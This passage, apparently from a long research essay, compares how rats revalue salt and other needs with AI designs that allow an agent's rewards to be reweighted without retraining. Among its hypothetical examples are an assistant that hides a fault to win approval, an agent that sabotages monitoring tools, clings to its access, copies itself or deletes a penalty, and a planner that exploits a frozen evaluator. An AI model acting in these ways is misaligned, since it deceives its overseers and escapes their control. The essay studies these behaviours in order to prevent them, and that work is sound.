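Byrnes corrected the account so that reward depends on the change in expectation. The animal receives a positive signal when it first thinks of salt, and another as the idea becomes a definite plan. If it drops the idea, it receives a negative signal equal in size to the two positive signals combined. The table shows both versions for a rat whose salt weight is +2, where the expectation of salt runs from 0 to 1.

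| What the rat is thinking | Expected salt | Reward for the level of expectation | Reward for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about salt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An idea of getting salt | 0.2 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| A definite plan | 0.8 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| The same plan, without acting | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Still the same plan | 0.8 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Something else | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Total | | +5.2 | 0 |

If reward depends on the level of the rat's expectation, the rat gets 5.2 from the daydream and would get more from a longer one, but if reward depends on the change in expectation, it gets nothing. When the rat carries out the plan under the change-based reward, its expectation also returns to zero as it eats, but the taste itself is worth 2, so the total is 2. Keramati and Gutkin's undiscounted reward for a fall in drive cancels out in the same way.

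The corrected version also explains how an animal can judge a hypothetical option without being rewarded for imagining it. The commenter who raised the problem described choosing dinner by imagining several dishes and noticing which seemed most appetising, with no wish to go on fantasising about them. Under the new rule, the size of the positive signal tells the planner how good each dish would be, and the negative signal that follows cancels the reward for imagining it.

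An agent might still hold on to a pleasant false expectation indefinitely. Byrnes replies that people can't expect whatever they like, because their world models have learned from past mistakes. Someone who tries to believe that food has appeared in an empty cupboard also thinks that they are fooling themselves, and that thought has led to disappointment before. This defence is only partial, and Byrnes accepts that people do cling to wishful ideas.

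In a 2022 review of the essay, Byrnes wrote that the explanation based on changes in expectation was probably right in other situations but not for the salt lever. Normally, when an animal suddenly expects something good, the cause is whatever it is doing or about to do, so the brainstem prompts it to continue vigorously. In the Michigan chamber, the rat was not the cause, but it happened to be attending to the lever at that moment, and nibbling it was the obvious next step. Other rats might have been attending to something else, which could be why some animals approach the cue and others the food dish. This explanation is plausible but loose, because almost any burst of activity would fit it.

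### LeCun's fixed cost and configurator

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed an artificial agent with a similar division. LeCun was then a leading AI researcher at Meta, and his paper sets out a plan for future systems, not a working one. Its agent tries to minimise a cost, which he describes as a level of discomfort:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s)

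TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a set of built-in terms for things like pain, hunger and a low battery. Learning can't alter these terms. TC is the *trainable critic*, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost, so it is a value function with the sign reversed. The weights u and v come from a *configurator*, a module that prepares the rest of the system for its current task. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour as an intrinsic cost.

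To plan, the agent proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the states they would lead to, and adds up the costs of those states. It then adjusts the actions to lower the total. When it can find no better plan, it carries out the first action or two and starts again. Because the cost is a known function and every module is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes on the proposal, contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to act to find out the cost of its actions.

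The design could handle the salt test in two ways. An intrinsic term could depend on the body's sodium level as well as the predicted taste, just as LeCun's hunger term depends on the energy supply. Or the configurator could reverse the weight of a salt term, from +1 when sodium is normal to −2 when it is low, so that brine reduces the total cost. But if the configurator had learned its settings only from experience, nothing would lead it to reverse the weight in a condition it had never encountered. A hard-wired connection from the sodium signal to the weight would solve this and serve the same function as Byrnes's steering subsystem.

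If the salt is further away than the agent plans, the agent has to rely on the critic, which lags behind a changed need like any cached value. LeCun trains the critic by taking a past state from memory, together with the intrinsic cost at some later time, and reducing the squared difference:

(IC(s at time t + δ) − TC(s at time t))²

The memory can hold imagined states as well as real ones. A depleted agent that imagined reaching the salt could score the imagined taste under its new need and use that score to train the critic, without tasting anything. Dayan and Berridge mention a similar possibility in animals, whose model of the world might retrain their cached values during rest or sleep. Training on imagined tastes would be faster than waiting for real brine, but the agent would first have to plan far enough ahead to imagine reaching the salt.

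Byrnes agrees with much of this design, but he objects in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) that LeCun describes the intrinsic cost in a few sentences and gives no code for it. The hunger term is easy to write because a program can read a battery gauge. LeCun also wants terms for perceiving joy in nearby people and for finding their pain unpleasant, but no gauge measures those.

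Byrnes imagines building such an evaluator by asking people to rate video frames on questions such as "Is a human in pain right now?" An engineer would train a network on the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The frozen network would then have to judge scenes unlike any the raters saw, and the critic would have to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent had tried. Their errors get worse when a capable planner searches for the lowest cost, because the search tends to find the cases they get wrong. An agent might discover that the network assigns a lower cost to videos with certain odd textures than to real happy people.

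The salt predictor has some protection against this because it never stops learning. People can make their mouths water a little by vividly imagining a salty cracker, but if they did this repeatedly and no cracker followed, the predictor should learn to ignore the trick. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be unchangeable so that the agent's behaviour can't drift. Byrnes's account of the rat allows a compromise, in which the rule "if sodium is low, salt is good" stays fixed and only the part that recognises salt keeps learning. But the compromise depends on the taste buds, which provide a reliable signal soon after each prediction. A predictor of human joy would need an equally reliable signal.

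### Agents that have parts of the design

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no agent that judges imagined futures with a fixed evaluator whose response depends on the agent's needs. The closest match is *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), whose agents use "intrinsic drive modules" to score imagined steps inside a world model. Each module takes the action and the predicted states before and after it, and returns a reward. The agent then trains an exploration policy on these rewards. The modules affect the world model only through the experiences that the policy collects, and in this respect they resemble a steering subsystem that judges the learned model from outside. But the modules aren't fixed, because they learn from past experience, and they encourage exploration rather than represent what the agent's body lacks.

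In *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026), a planner receives a picture of the place it should reach. It imagines many sequences of actions and scores each by how close the predicted final state is to the picture, comparing the two in the model's internal code. It then keeps the best candidates and generates new ones like them. The paper reports that the score doesn't always improve as a plan gets nearer to the right route, so the planner can get stuck. A short extra phase of training addresses this by making worse plans score worse. An innate evaluator that worked on internal codes would also need to score worse plans worse, because a planner chooses among plans by their scores. A new picture changes this planner's target at once, but someone has to supply the picture.

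*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) proposes System M, a controller much like LeCun's configurator, which would decide what a system attends to, which rewards it uses and when it switches between ways of learning. The paper lists existing work on separate parts of such a controller, including curiosity rewards and methods that choose which past experiences to replay, but leaves the full specification for later.

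Yoshida and colleagues gave their robots a fixed drive formula that turns nutrient levels into reward, but they used it to train a policy, not to judge plans. Combining the formula with a world model would allow a direct test. Engineers could train a robot's world model and its predictor of incoming charge while the battery stayed above 80%, apply the drive formula to the predictor's output, and then let the battery fall to 5% for the first time. If the robot drove past its dock, they could check whether it had failed to consider the trip, failed to predict the charge, or given the charge the wrong value.

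## Which of these designs does the animal evidence support?

If that robot drove past its dock, its engineers could look inside to see which part had failed. Nobody can read a rat's predictions that way, so psychologists have to find situations in which rats built to different designs would behave differently. The salt lever alone can't distinguish the designs, because at least four of them would make a rat run to it.

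The rats may have stored a separate prediction of salt for each lever and weighted it according to their bodily state. They may have planned by imagining the brine and scoring it correctly for their new condition. An innate rule may have responded to a short-term prediction of a salty taste. Or their value function may have generalised from mild salt shortages earlier in life, when their faintly salty feed would have tasted good.

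The four explanations make different predictions about a rat that has a new need and has never tasted the outcome in that condition:

| Explanation | Outcome a few steps away | Outcome a moment away | Does it matter whether the rat's own action brought the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately weighted values | Behaviour changes at once | Behaviour changes at once | Yes, if the rat stores values for actions |
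| Planning with a world model | At once if the rat can score outcomes for unfamiliar needs, otherwise after tasting | The same | Yes |
| Innate rule acting on short-term predictions | Little change before tasting | Behaviour changes at once | No |
| Generalisation from earlier life | At once if the outcome resembles something familiar | The same | Yes |

### Thirsty rats that ignored sugar water

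In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, the psychologists Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without rewards. Only the sugar water relieves thirst, so a rat that understood its situation should have favoured the action that had earned it. The rats showed no such preference.

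Other rats, which had consumed both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty before the test, did favour the sugar-water action. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, which means finding out what an outcome is worth in a particular condition by consuming it in that condition.

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found the same pattern when a need went away. They trained 32 thirsty rats to press a lever for a flavoured carbohydrate drink. Before training, half the rats had tasted the drink while thirsty, and the other half while they had free access to water. In the test, which again gave no rewards, some rats were thirsty and others had drunk their fill. The table shows each group's presses as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

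| Condition in the test | Tasted the drink before training while | Presses in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 66% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The well-watered rats that had never tasted this drink in that condition pressed at least as much as the thirsty rats. When the experimenters turned the drink back on, both well-watered groups pressed less, at 71% and 77% of their training level, compared with 85% and 96% for the thirsty groups. So the drink was worth less to the well-watered rats, but those that hadn't tasted it while well-watered didn't act on this until it arrived. Each group had only eight rats, but the difference between the 40% group and the other three was statistically significant.

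In a further experiment, 36 rats learned that the lever earned one drink and the chain earned another. They had tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. Once they had drunk their fill, they cut back selectively on the action that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty. General sluggishness would have reduced both actions equally. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, tested the opposite change. Rats that learned to press while they had plenty of water pressed more when thirsty only if they had tasted the drink while thirsty.

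These rats had separately learned which action led to which drink and how good the drink was in their present condition, and they combined the two. They planned with remembered values, much as MuZero plans with learned predictions of reward. A planner with access to the true reward rule would not have needed to taste the drink in that condition first.

Separately weighted values fit these results badly. If a hungry rat kept a separate prediction of water for each action, it would have learned that the lever brought water, and thirst would then have raised the lever's value at once. In the second version of the reward-bases model, an agent learns little about a reward it doesn't currently need, which explains why rats that hadn't earlier tasted the sugar water while thirsty had no preference. But the rats that had tasted it while thirsty also learned about the lever while hungry, so this version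 wrongly predicts that they would have no preference either.

### The lever and the flap

To eat, a rat in these experiments had to press a lever, then walk to the food tray and push open a flap. In Balleine's 1992 study, changing the rats' hunger affected the two actions differently. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* quotes the summary in a later review by Dickinson and Balleine. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full still pressed the lever often but did not go to the tray. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but went to the tray often. Neither group had eaten the food at its new hunger level before the test.

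The same rat therefore used an out-of-date value for the first step and a current one for the second. Smell could explain this, because food odours might reach a rat at the flap but not at the lever. In a 1995 follow-up study that tested the effect of distance more systematically, an earlier taste in the new condition made a slight difference to actions with almost immediate results and a larger difference to actions with later ones. In Michigan, the brine followed its cue immediately.

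Byrnes retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put it in his mouth. Byrnes takes this as a sign that bodily predictions respond weakly to a distant prospect. In an update from January 2026, he calls his account oversimplified, because after the gagging even the distant idea of watermelon would presumably have turned Dickinson's stomach. So at least in people, some bodily predictions seem able to respond to distant prospects.

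In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine (1994) distinguish cues from actions, whereas Byrnes distinguishes near outcomes from distant ones. In their theory, a cue for an outcome affects behaviour according to the animal's current need, even if the animal has never had the outcome in that state. The value of an outcome that the animal works for, however, depends on incentive learning. Opening the flap is an action, which favours Byrnes, unless we count it as approaching a cue for food.

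Neither division covers every case. Rats that learned while thirsty to work for sugar solution and for saline favoured the sugar when they became hungry, apparently without first learning its value while hungry. Thirsty rats eat less, so these rats may already have been somewhat hungry during training.

### When sugar water tastes like water

Shipley and Colwill repeated the hunger-to-thirst experiment in 1996 and got a different result. Their rats favoured the sugar-water action as soon as they were thirsty, although they had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. The solution was weaker than the one in the original experiments. When Dickinson and Balleine tried a weak solution, their rats also changed their preference immediately.

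Their explanation is that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives, so they had already done their incentive learning in their home cages before the experiment.

If ordinary drinking water can prepare a rat for weak sugar water, then ordinary feed might have prepared the Michigan rats for brine, as Byrnes suggests. Experimenters can ensure that a rat has never been severely short of salt, but it is much harder to rule out a brief, mild shortage months earlier.

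The rats in the sugar-water experiments also generalised little. A lifetime of drinking water when thirsty carried over to weak sugar water but not to the stronger solution. If earlier experience explains the Michigan result, a few mouthfuls of faintly salty feed during a slight shortage must have carried over to intensely salty brine that had always disgusted the rats. Researchers could test this by raising one group of rats with occasional mild sodium shortages and another with a constant, generous supply. If earlier experience is the explanation, the first group should be much more strongly drawn to the salt lever.

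### Pressing a lever that never gave salt

A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas at first seems to contradict the distance account. Rats had to press a lever and then walk to a drink, yet their pressing changed as soon as they were short of salt. The control groups make this the most informative experiment of the set.

In Byrnes's simplified version, a cage had a lever and two doors, one leading to salt water and the other to plain water. For one group of rats, pressing the lever opened the salt-water door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the other group, the doors were reversed. Both groups had access to salt water equally often. The experimenters then disconnected the lever, sealed the doors and gave the rats injections that produced a strong need for salt.

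Both groups pressed the lever equally often. How much the rats pressed depended on whether they needed salt and how often they had encountered the salt water in training, not on whether pressing had ever produced salt.

Three of the four explanations have difficulty with this result. A planner that valued salt correctly would press more if pressing had opened the salt-water door, and so would a rat with a separate prediction of salt for each action. Earlier experience has a similar difficulty, because rats that had learned from their feed that salt is good in a shortage should favour the action that leads to salt, just as the rats in the thirst experiments used what they had learned to choose between actions.

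Byrnes suggests that the drink came too long after the press for the rats to link the lever with a salty taste, so they linked the taste with the cage. When they needed salt, being in the cage made them weakly expect it, and the innate rule then made them more likely to do whatever they were thinking of doing. A lever is an obvious thing for a restless rat to press. A version of reward bases could make the same prediction if it stored values only for places and a high value made the rat more active in general.

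The equal pressing could also mean that the rats never learned which door the lever opened. This is not the most likely explanation, because Lopez and colleagues' rats learned a similar distinction between a lever and a chain.

The Michigan rats chose the right lever. Dickinson and Nicholas's rats became more active in a place where they had met salt, but their new need did not direct them to the action that had produced it. A robot that worked like the second group would become more active when its battery ran low in a room where it had once charged, but it might press the switch for the blinds as readily as the switch for the charger.

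### Mild brine and strong brine

The designs also differ on which salty drink a depleted rat should like best. Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, write that salt-depleted rats still preferred a moderate solution to a very strong one, and they attribute the finding to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. But that paper argues the point in general terms, using three salt concentrations as an example. Its salt experiment used a single strength of brine and did not offer the rats a choice. The 2013 experiment also used a milder solution, but in a separate test. The preference is plausible because a moderate drink supplies sodium with less risk of an overdose, but these experiments did not measure it.

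If the preference is real, a single weight for salt can't explain it, because the strongest brine would always be worth the most to a depleted rat.

Smith and Read solve this with two bodily signals, one for the need for sodium and the other for the need to avoid too much salt in the blood. In their example, a moderate solution supplies 0.5 units of sodium and carries no danger. A strong solution supplies 1 unit and has a danger of −1, which is always weighted by 2. The value of each drink is the weighted sum:

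| Weight on sodium | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3.0 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 3 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +3.0 |

The first three rows use Smith and Read's own weights. The strong solution becomes attractive once the sodium weight rises above 2, but the moderate one stays better until the weight reaches 4. The last row extends their example to an extreme shortage, where the order reverses. The additive κ model never reverses the order, so experimenters could compare the two models by offering both drinks to rats with increasingly severe shortages.

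Smith and Read suggest other sources for the negative signal, including thirst and an inborn disgust at very salty tastes. Experiments could also distinguish between these. For instance, if strong brine is unattractive because it makes a rat thirsty, depriving a salt-depleted rat of water should put it off the strong solution more than the moderate one.

One explanation is that the cue lets the rat imagine tasting the brine again, which would be a kind of planning. But an agent with one reward base for sodium and another for excess salt would compute the same sums without planning.

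### Does the salt response need planning?

Dayan and Berridge regard the Michigan rats' behaviour as model-based. In the discussion of *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a commenter took the same view and suggested that the rats imagined the outcome and how it would feel. Millidge disagreed. He thinks the result is consistent with planning but more likely comes from a model-free subcortical system whose learned values can be reweighted.

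His main argument is that needs change throughout the day, and if each change made the brain's cached values obsolete, the parts of the brain that learn them would be worse than useless, because they would keep driving the animal toward goals it no longer has. He adds that insects, which have no cortex, also adjust their behaviour to their needs.

Millidge's argument shows that something simpler than cortical planning can handle ordinary needs, but it doesn't extend to the salt result. The insects in his argument adjust to needs such as hunger, and an animal can learn from daily experience what food is worth when it is hungry. Only an unfamiliar need can distinguish reweighting from that kind of learning.

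Dickinson and Nicholas's result is better evidence for his view. If the rats had been planning how to get salt, their pressing would have depended on what pressing had led to, but it did not.

Other experiments show that rats store more than one number for each kind of reward. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Holland in which experimenters paired a cue for a food with illness. The animals then developed an aversion to the food itself, although it had been absent when they fell ill. The cue must have called up the particular food in enough detail for the animals to learn something new about it. A stored prediction of "so much food" would not have allowed this. Byrnes describes a 1960 experiment by Gonzalez and Diamond in which rats walked down a hallway to an empty box. The experimenters later put them directly into the box, which was now full of food. When the rats were next in the hallway,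 they ran. An agent that only reweighted stored predictions would not have run, because it had never gone down the hallway and found food.

So rats can plan, but that doesn't mean they planned when they approached the salt lever. The Fos increases in the 2013 experiment don't show whether they did, because they appeared in both frontal areas of the cortex and deeper structures. The two sides are also closer than they seem, since Byrnes described his short-term predictors in the same discussion as at least vaguely similar to Millidge's reward bases.

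### What an engineer can infer

Instant revaluation is a real effect that several laboratories have found with different cues. Byrnes notes that the effects in this literature are often large, with one group of rats pressing a lever twice as often as another. But rats revalue a cue for something that is about to happen much more readily than an action whose result is several steps away, and practice makes them even less flexible. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had pressed a lever enough times kept pressing it after the outcome had lost its value.

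The evidence rules out an agent that has only cached values, but it doesn't establish which other design is right. A mixture fits these experiments best, with an innate rule judging what is about to happen and a planner with remembered values evaluating the rest. Reward bases for places, with a short reach, would explain the near outcomes about as well. Byrnes ranks revaluation experiments low among ways to learn how brains work, because he can usually think of several explanations for any one result. He expects to learn more from tracing which neurons connect to which, and from seeing what an animal does when experimenters stimulate or destroy particular cells.

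An engineer doesn't need to copy the rats' limits. The thirsty rats needed a taste of sugar water because the part of the brain that stored the link between the lever and the drink apparently had no access to the rule that drinking is good when thirsty. In a robot, the same planner can use both the link and the rule.

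## Does the brain show that an AI's wants can be redirected without retraining?

An engineer who doesn't need to copy the rats' limits might still hope to copy what their brains do well. Millidge thinks this is possible, and most of his evidence is ordinary hunger. In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, he argues that bodily needs redirect learned behaviour all day long, in people as well as rats, so it must be possible to redirect a machine's learned behaviour too. The argument runs as follows:

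1. Simple control loops, mostly in the hypothalamus, change what a far more complex learned system pursues.
2. The changes take effect at once, without retraining.
3. Animals and people very rarely fight them.
4. Insects have such loops too, so the mechanism is ancient and probably simple.
5. Therefore some learning algorithms let an outside system adjust their objectives, and engineers can look for them and build them.

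In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes describes one of these loops. Fat cells release a hormone called leptin. When an animal has little fat, its low leptin makes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus more active, and these neurons make the animal hungry and cause it to use less energy. As the animal gains fat, its leptin rises and the neurons become less active. The learned parts of the brain supply all the information about refrigerators and restaurants, and the loop changes only how much food matters.

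Millidge wants engineers to build similar loops around learning agents. He calls the more elaborate versions "value programs". Designers could use them to correct a mistaken reward, limit how hard an agent pursues any one aim, or make it hold back when it is unsure of its reward. He accepts that current model-free agents don't allow this and that the evidence for large systems is speculative.

### How well do the premises hold?

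Hunger is weak evidence that the change needs no retraining, because animals can learn from daily experience what food is worth when they are hungry. The salt experiments avoid this problem, but in the Michigan one the brine came immediately after its cue. With more distant outcomes, such as the sugar water, rats often had to taste the outcome before a new need changed their behavior. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a new need immediately changes how animals respond to things close at hand. That is much less useful for controlling an AI system whose plans run for weeks.

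Millidge lists exceptions to the claim that people rarely fight their needs. People with bulimia eat and then vomit, which eases some of their hunger while they absorb few calories. Severe depression seems to stop a person's mood from returning to its usual level. He suspects that many people would remove the feedback loops if they could, so that their pleasure never faded.

Byrnes gives a better counterexample in *Reward Function Design*, a collection of ideas from late 2025. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be good according to their innate reward function but is bad according to their learned values, and they act on the learned values. Some people who are already addicted take disulfiram, which makes drinking alcohol unpleasant, or naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids. In effect, they edit their own reward function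 to match their learned values.

We usually admire this, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see a learned system override it and then rewrite it. Although such cases may be rare, they involve people who understand how the drug would change them, and a capable AI might understand its own reward at least as well.

The mechanism's age is also a doubtful reason to think it is simple. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, reported in Asterisk, found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, the regions that do the steering in Byrnes's account. The mechanism has had a long time to evolve, and it apparently became complicated.

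The brain's learning circuitry may be simpler than the system that steers it. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for associative learning. This looks like one simple learning circuit repeated about 20 times with different training signals. If so, engineers could copy the circuit fairly easily but would still have to work out what signals to send it.

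### A separate value for each reason

Byrnes proposed a learner of this kind in 2021, in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*. He expects the reward of an advanced AI to be a sum of many parts. One part might reward the system for predicting speech correctly, another for following yesterday's instruction, and another for following last week's. Normally the programmers add the parts together before the system learns, so it learns a single value for each thought or plan.

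He proposes keeping a separate value for each part, as reward bases do, and adding the values only when the system compares options. With equal weights, it would choose exactly as before.

Suppose an AI assistant finds a fault in its own work and considers two plans. Its reward has three parts: following the user's instructions, winning the supervisor's approval, and finishing quickly.

| Plan | Instructions | Approval | Speed | Total | Total without approval | Lowest part |
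|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the fault | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Report the fault | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

An ordinary value function would store only the totals, 6 and 5, so the engineers could see that the assistant preferred to hide the fault, but not why. With separate values, they can see that the preference comes from expected approval. This is the first benefit Byrnes claims. His example is an AI thinking about its own thought processes, perhaps to improve them in a way its makers would welcome, or perhaps to sabotage the tools they use to monitor it. A single overall value would be high in both cases.

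The second benefit is control. If the engineers decide that rewarding approval was a mistake, they leave that column out of the sum, and the assistant immediately prefers to report the fault. They don't have to wait for the old motive to fade slowly, as it did in the man who kept watching football. They could also give the columns different weights, or compare plans by their lowest value so that the assistant acts only when every part of the reward supports the plan. Comparing plans this way also favours reporting the fault.

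Byrnes expects this to add at most a few percent to the computing needed. In a network with a million parameters and 512 units in its last layer, 19 more value outputs would add 9,747 parameters, or about 1%. He also thinks splitting up unrelated rewards might help the network learn. Later in 2021 he added that the brain does more or less the same thing.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) built a working version at Sony, described in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They modified soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, to learn a separate value estimate for each part of the reward. The new agent performed about as well as the original. They also devised a measure of how much each part influences the agent's decisions, and used it to find and fix faults in their agents and test environments. A commenter on Byrnes's essay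 noted that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had also used extra prediction outputs, mostly for diagnosis.

These tools show which reward an agent expects from a plan, but not how it will earn that reward. An assistant could expect the same approval from good work as from a convincing lie, and the approval column would show 5 in both cases. Byrnes hopes only to make the value system "less than totally useless" for interpretability, which fairly describes the benefit.

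### Old habits still come to mind

Keeping a separate value for each kind of reward doesn't change the policy, the part of Byrnes's design that proposes thoughts and actions. The policy learned to propose whatever the old total rewarded, and it will keep doing so until further training changes it. Byrnes could also give each kind of reward its own policy, but he estimates that this would take several times as much computation.

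Byrnes replies to this objection in the essay, arguing that the value check would catch the old suggestions. Someone who suddenly stopped caring about admiration would still think of telling a joke or watching football, but would find the idea unappealing and drop it. They might sometimes act out of habit. Byrnes considers this acceptable because an AI is dangerous mainly when it comes up with clever new plans, and he believes that such planning almost always involves consulting the value function.

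Choosing among plans with new weights works well when engineers want an agent to stop doing something, because the agent only has to reject its old plans. It works less well when they want the agent to start doing something, because new weights can favour a plan only if the agent considers it. Suppose the old policy generates the best plan under the new weights 1% of the time. If each plan is an independent draw, an agent that considers ten before acting has about a 10% chance of seeing the best one, and an agent that considers 100 has a 63% chance. Thinking for longer can therefore shorten the lag, but it doesn't remove it.

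Habits may matter more than Byrnes allows. An agent that takes thousands of small actions a day, such as sending routine messages or approving payments, might save time by not checking each one against its values. Changing the weights wouldn't affect the unchecked actions. An engineer could require a check whenever the weights had recently changed, but the agent would run more slowly during that period.

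### How quickly do trained agents follow new weights?

Some early tests of how quickly artificial agents respond to changed rewards gave discouraging results. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) describes a test of local change adaptation, in which experimenters change the reward in one part of an environment and measure how well the agent uses its model of the world to adjust. An ideal planner would score zero. MuZero did better than a standard model-free learner but fell well short of the ideal, even on Mountain Car, a simple task in which a weak car has to climb a hill.

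The paper suggests a possible cause, which is that a model that partly learns from the agent's current behaviour also learns some of its habits. Such a model can learn a single task with less experience, but it seems to adapt more slowly when the reward changes. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) applied an improved version of the test to two other methods, and both adapted poorly. So planning with a learned model is not enough to make an agent redirectable.

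Agents trained to take reward weights as an input respond much faster. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), an agent played a game for 1,000 steps, or about a minute, and had its reward weights changed at step 500. It began to rotate the game's pieces much more often, without any retraining. Its rewards took a little longer to follow because the network has a memory layer that carries information over from earlier steps, which can cause a slight lag even when the learned parameters never change.

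The same paper gives a reason to test such controls before relying on them. Only one of the agents it compared was controllable, and two common performance measures did not reliably reveal this. An agent can therefore score well on them without responding properly when someone changes its weights. In the game Snake, the weight on one objective worked in reverse, so an engineer who turned it up in an emergency would make things worse. The paper takes this as a hint that the reward was badly designed.

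*AMOR* (2025) trains one policy for simulated characters and robots to work under many different reward weights. Engineers can then tune the weights after training and transfer difficult movements to physical robots. A higher-level policy can also choose the weights to suit the task, much as the hypothalamus does for the cortex.

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer still to the brain's arrangement. Its designers first train a four-legged robot to work under different weightings of its objectives. They then freeze that policy and train a separate "weight adjuster" that chooses the weights from moment to moment. The adjuster acts less often than the policy that moves the legs, and it pays a penalty for abrupt changes:

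penalty = λ × (sum of the squared changes in the weights)

The coefficient λ ranges from 0.02 to 0.5. It is high when the robot is stable and low when its commands or posture are changing fast. If the weights on two objectives switch from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the squared changes add up to 0.72. The penalty is then 0.36 at the highest λ and 0.014 at the lowest. A robot carrying loose boxes could drop them if its priorities changed too suddenly. Byrnes compared control of an AI to a steering wheel that must act without delay, but turning the wheel too sharply can make a driver lose control of the car.

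The adjuster also shows how limited these controls can be. It uses a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so it can make an objective more or less important but can't turn an aversion into an attraction the way the rats' need for salt did. The policy was also trained with such weightings, so the robot resembles an animal moving between familiar degrees of hunger.

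*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) handles a larger change, in which whole objectives appear or disappear while the system runs. Each objective has its own policy, and the policies bid to choose the next action. A policy should bid higher when its objective is more urgent in the current situation. The system removes a policy when its objective disappears and adds a copy of the same trained policy when a new objective appears. This did substantially better than a single policy for all the objectives. Copying works because the objectives all belong to one family, such as reaching different places, so it would not help if the new objective were to tell the truth.

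These agents are more direct proof than any animal that people can build a learned system and redirect it without retraining. But they play games, move robots and reach targets, and their designers chose the objectives in advance. Millidge's argument is about more general intelligence, and the brain is still the main example of that.

### Wants that have no weight of their own

A commenter on Millidge's essay objected that people are barely aligned with one another on average, so copying the brain might not produce a safe AI. Millidge answered that people follow their basic needs very consistently. He thinks they are less reliable about morality because the hypothalamus has direct drives for food and water but not for morality. People learn moral ideals from their culture or develop them from more basic rewards.

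This reply supports his claim about bodily needs, but it weakens the case for using the same method on the aims that matter most in AI, which are aims like honesty rather than recharging a battery. If the brain's method works well for hunger but poorly for honesty, engineers who want an honest AI will need a method that evolution apparently did not produce.

Byrnes's proposal has the same limit, because engineers can reweight only the parts of the reward that they separated in advance. Some wants also serve every part. Suppose the AI assistant has learned that keeping its access to the company's computers helps with all its work, and that this is worth 2 for instructions, 2 for approval and 2 for speed. Setting the weight on approval to zero reduces the total from 6 to 4, so the assistant still wants access. Setting all three weights to zero would remove the want, but it would also leave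 the assistant with no reason to do anything. The engineers could instead add a penalty for holding on to access, but they would have to think of doing so.

A new penalty may also have no effect at first. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, published in July 2026, Byrnes points out that in most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a part of the reward that has never been triggered doesn't influence what the agent currently wants. Suppose the designers include a penalty for the agent copying itself to another computer, which it has never done. The agent could still predict a penalty of zero, so raising the penalty's weight would change nothing. A capable agent might even delete the penalty before it took effect.

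The Michigan rats avoided this problem because they had tasted brine many times and learned to predict it. An AI would also need to predict the forbidden event itself. Its designers could train a detector on simulated examples or recordings of other systems, without waiting for the agent to cause the event.

The same commenter made the more basic objection that being able to change an agent's goals is useful only while someone controls the agent. The commenter expects any AI of human ability or better to gain autonomy eventually. Millidge replied that simple control loops control far more complex systems very effectively. That is true of the hypothalamus, but an animal can't easily access its own hypothalamus, whereas a software agent may be able to reach the files that hold its weights. Showing that the weights work doesn't settle whether the agent would want to change them.

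### Is the rat's appetite evolution's goal?

In a 2020 essay, Byrnes used the salt experiment as an example of successful inner alignment, which means getting an agent to pursue the goal its designer intended. He wrote that the genome was "trying" to make rats seek salt when they needed it, and that it had succeeded even though the rats had never needed salt before.

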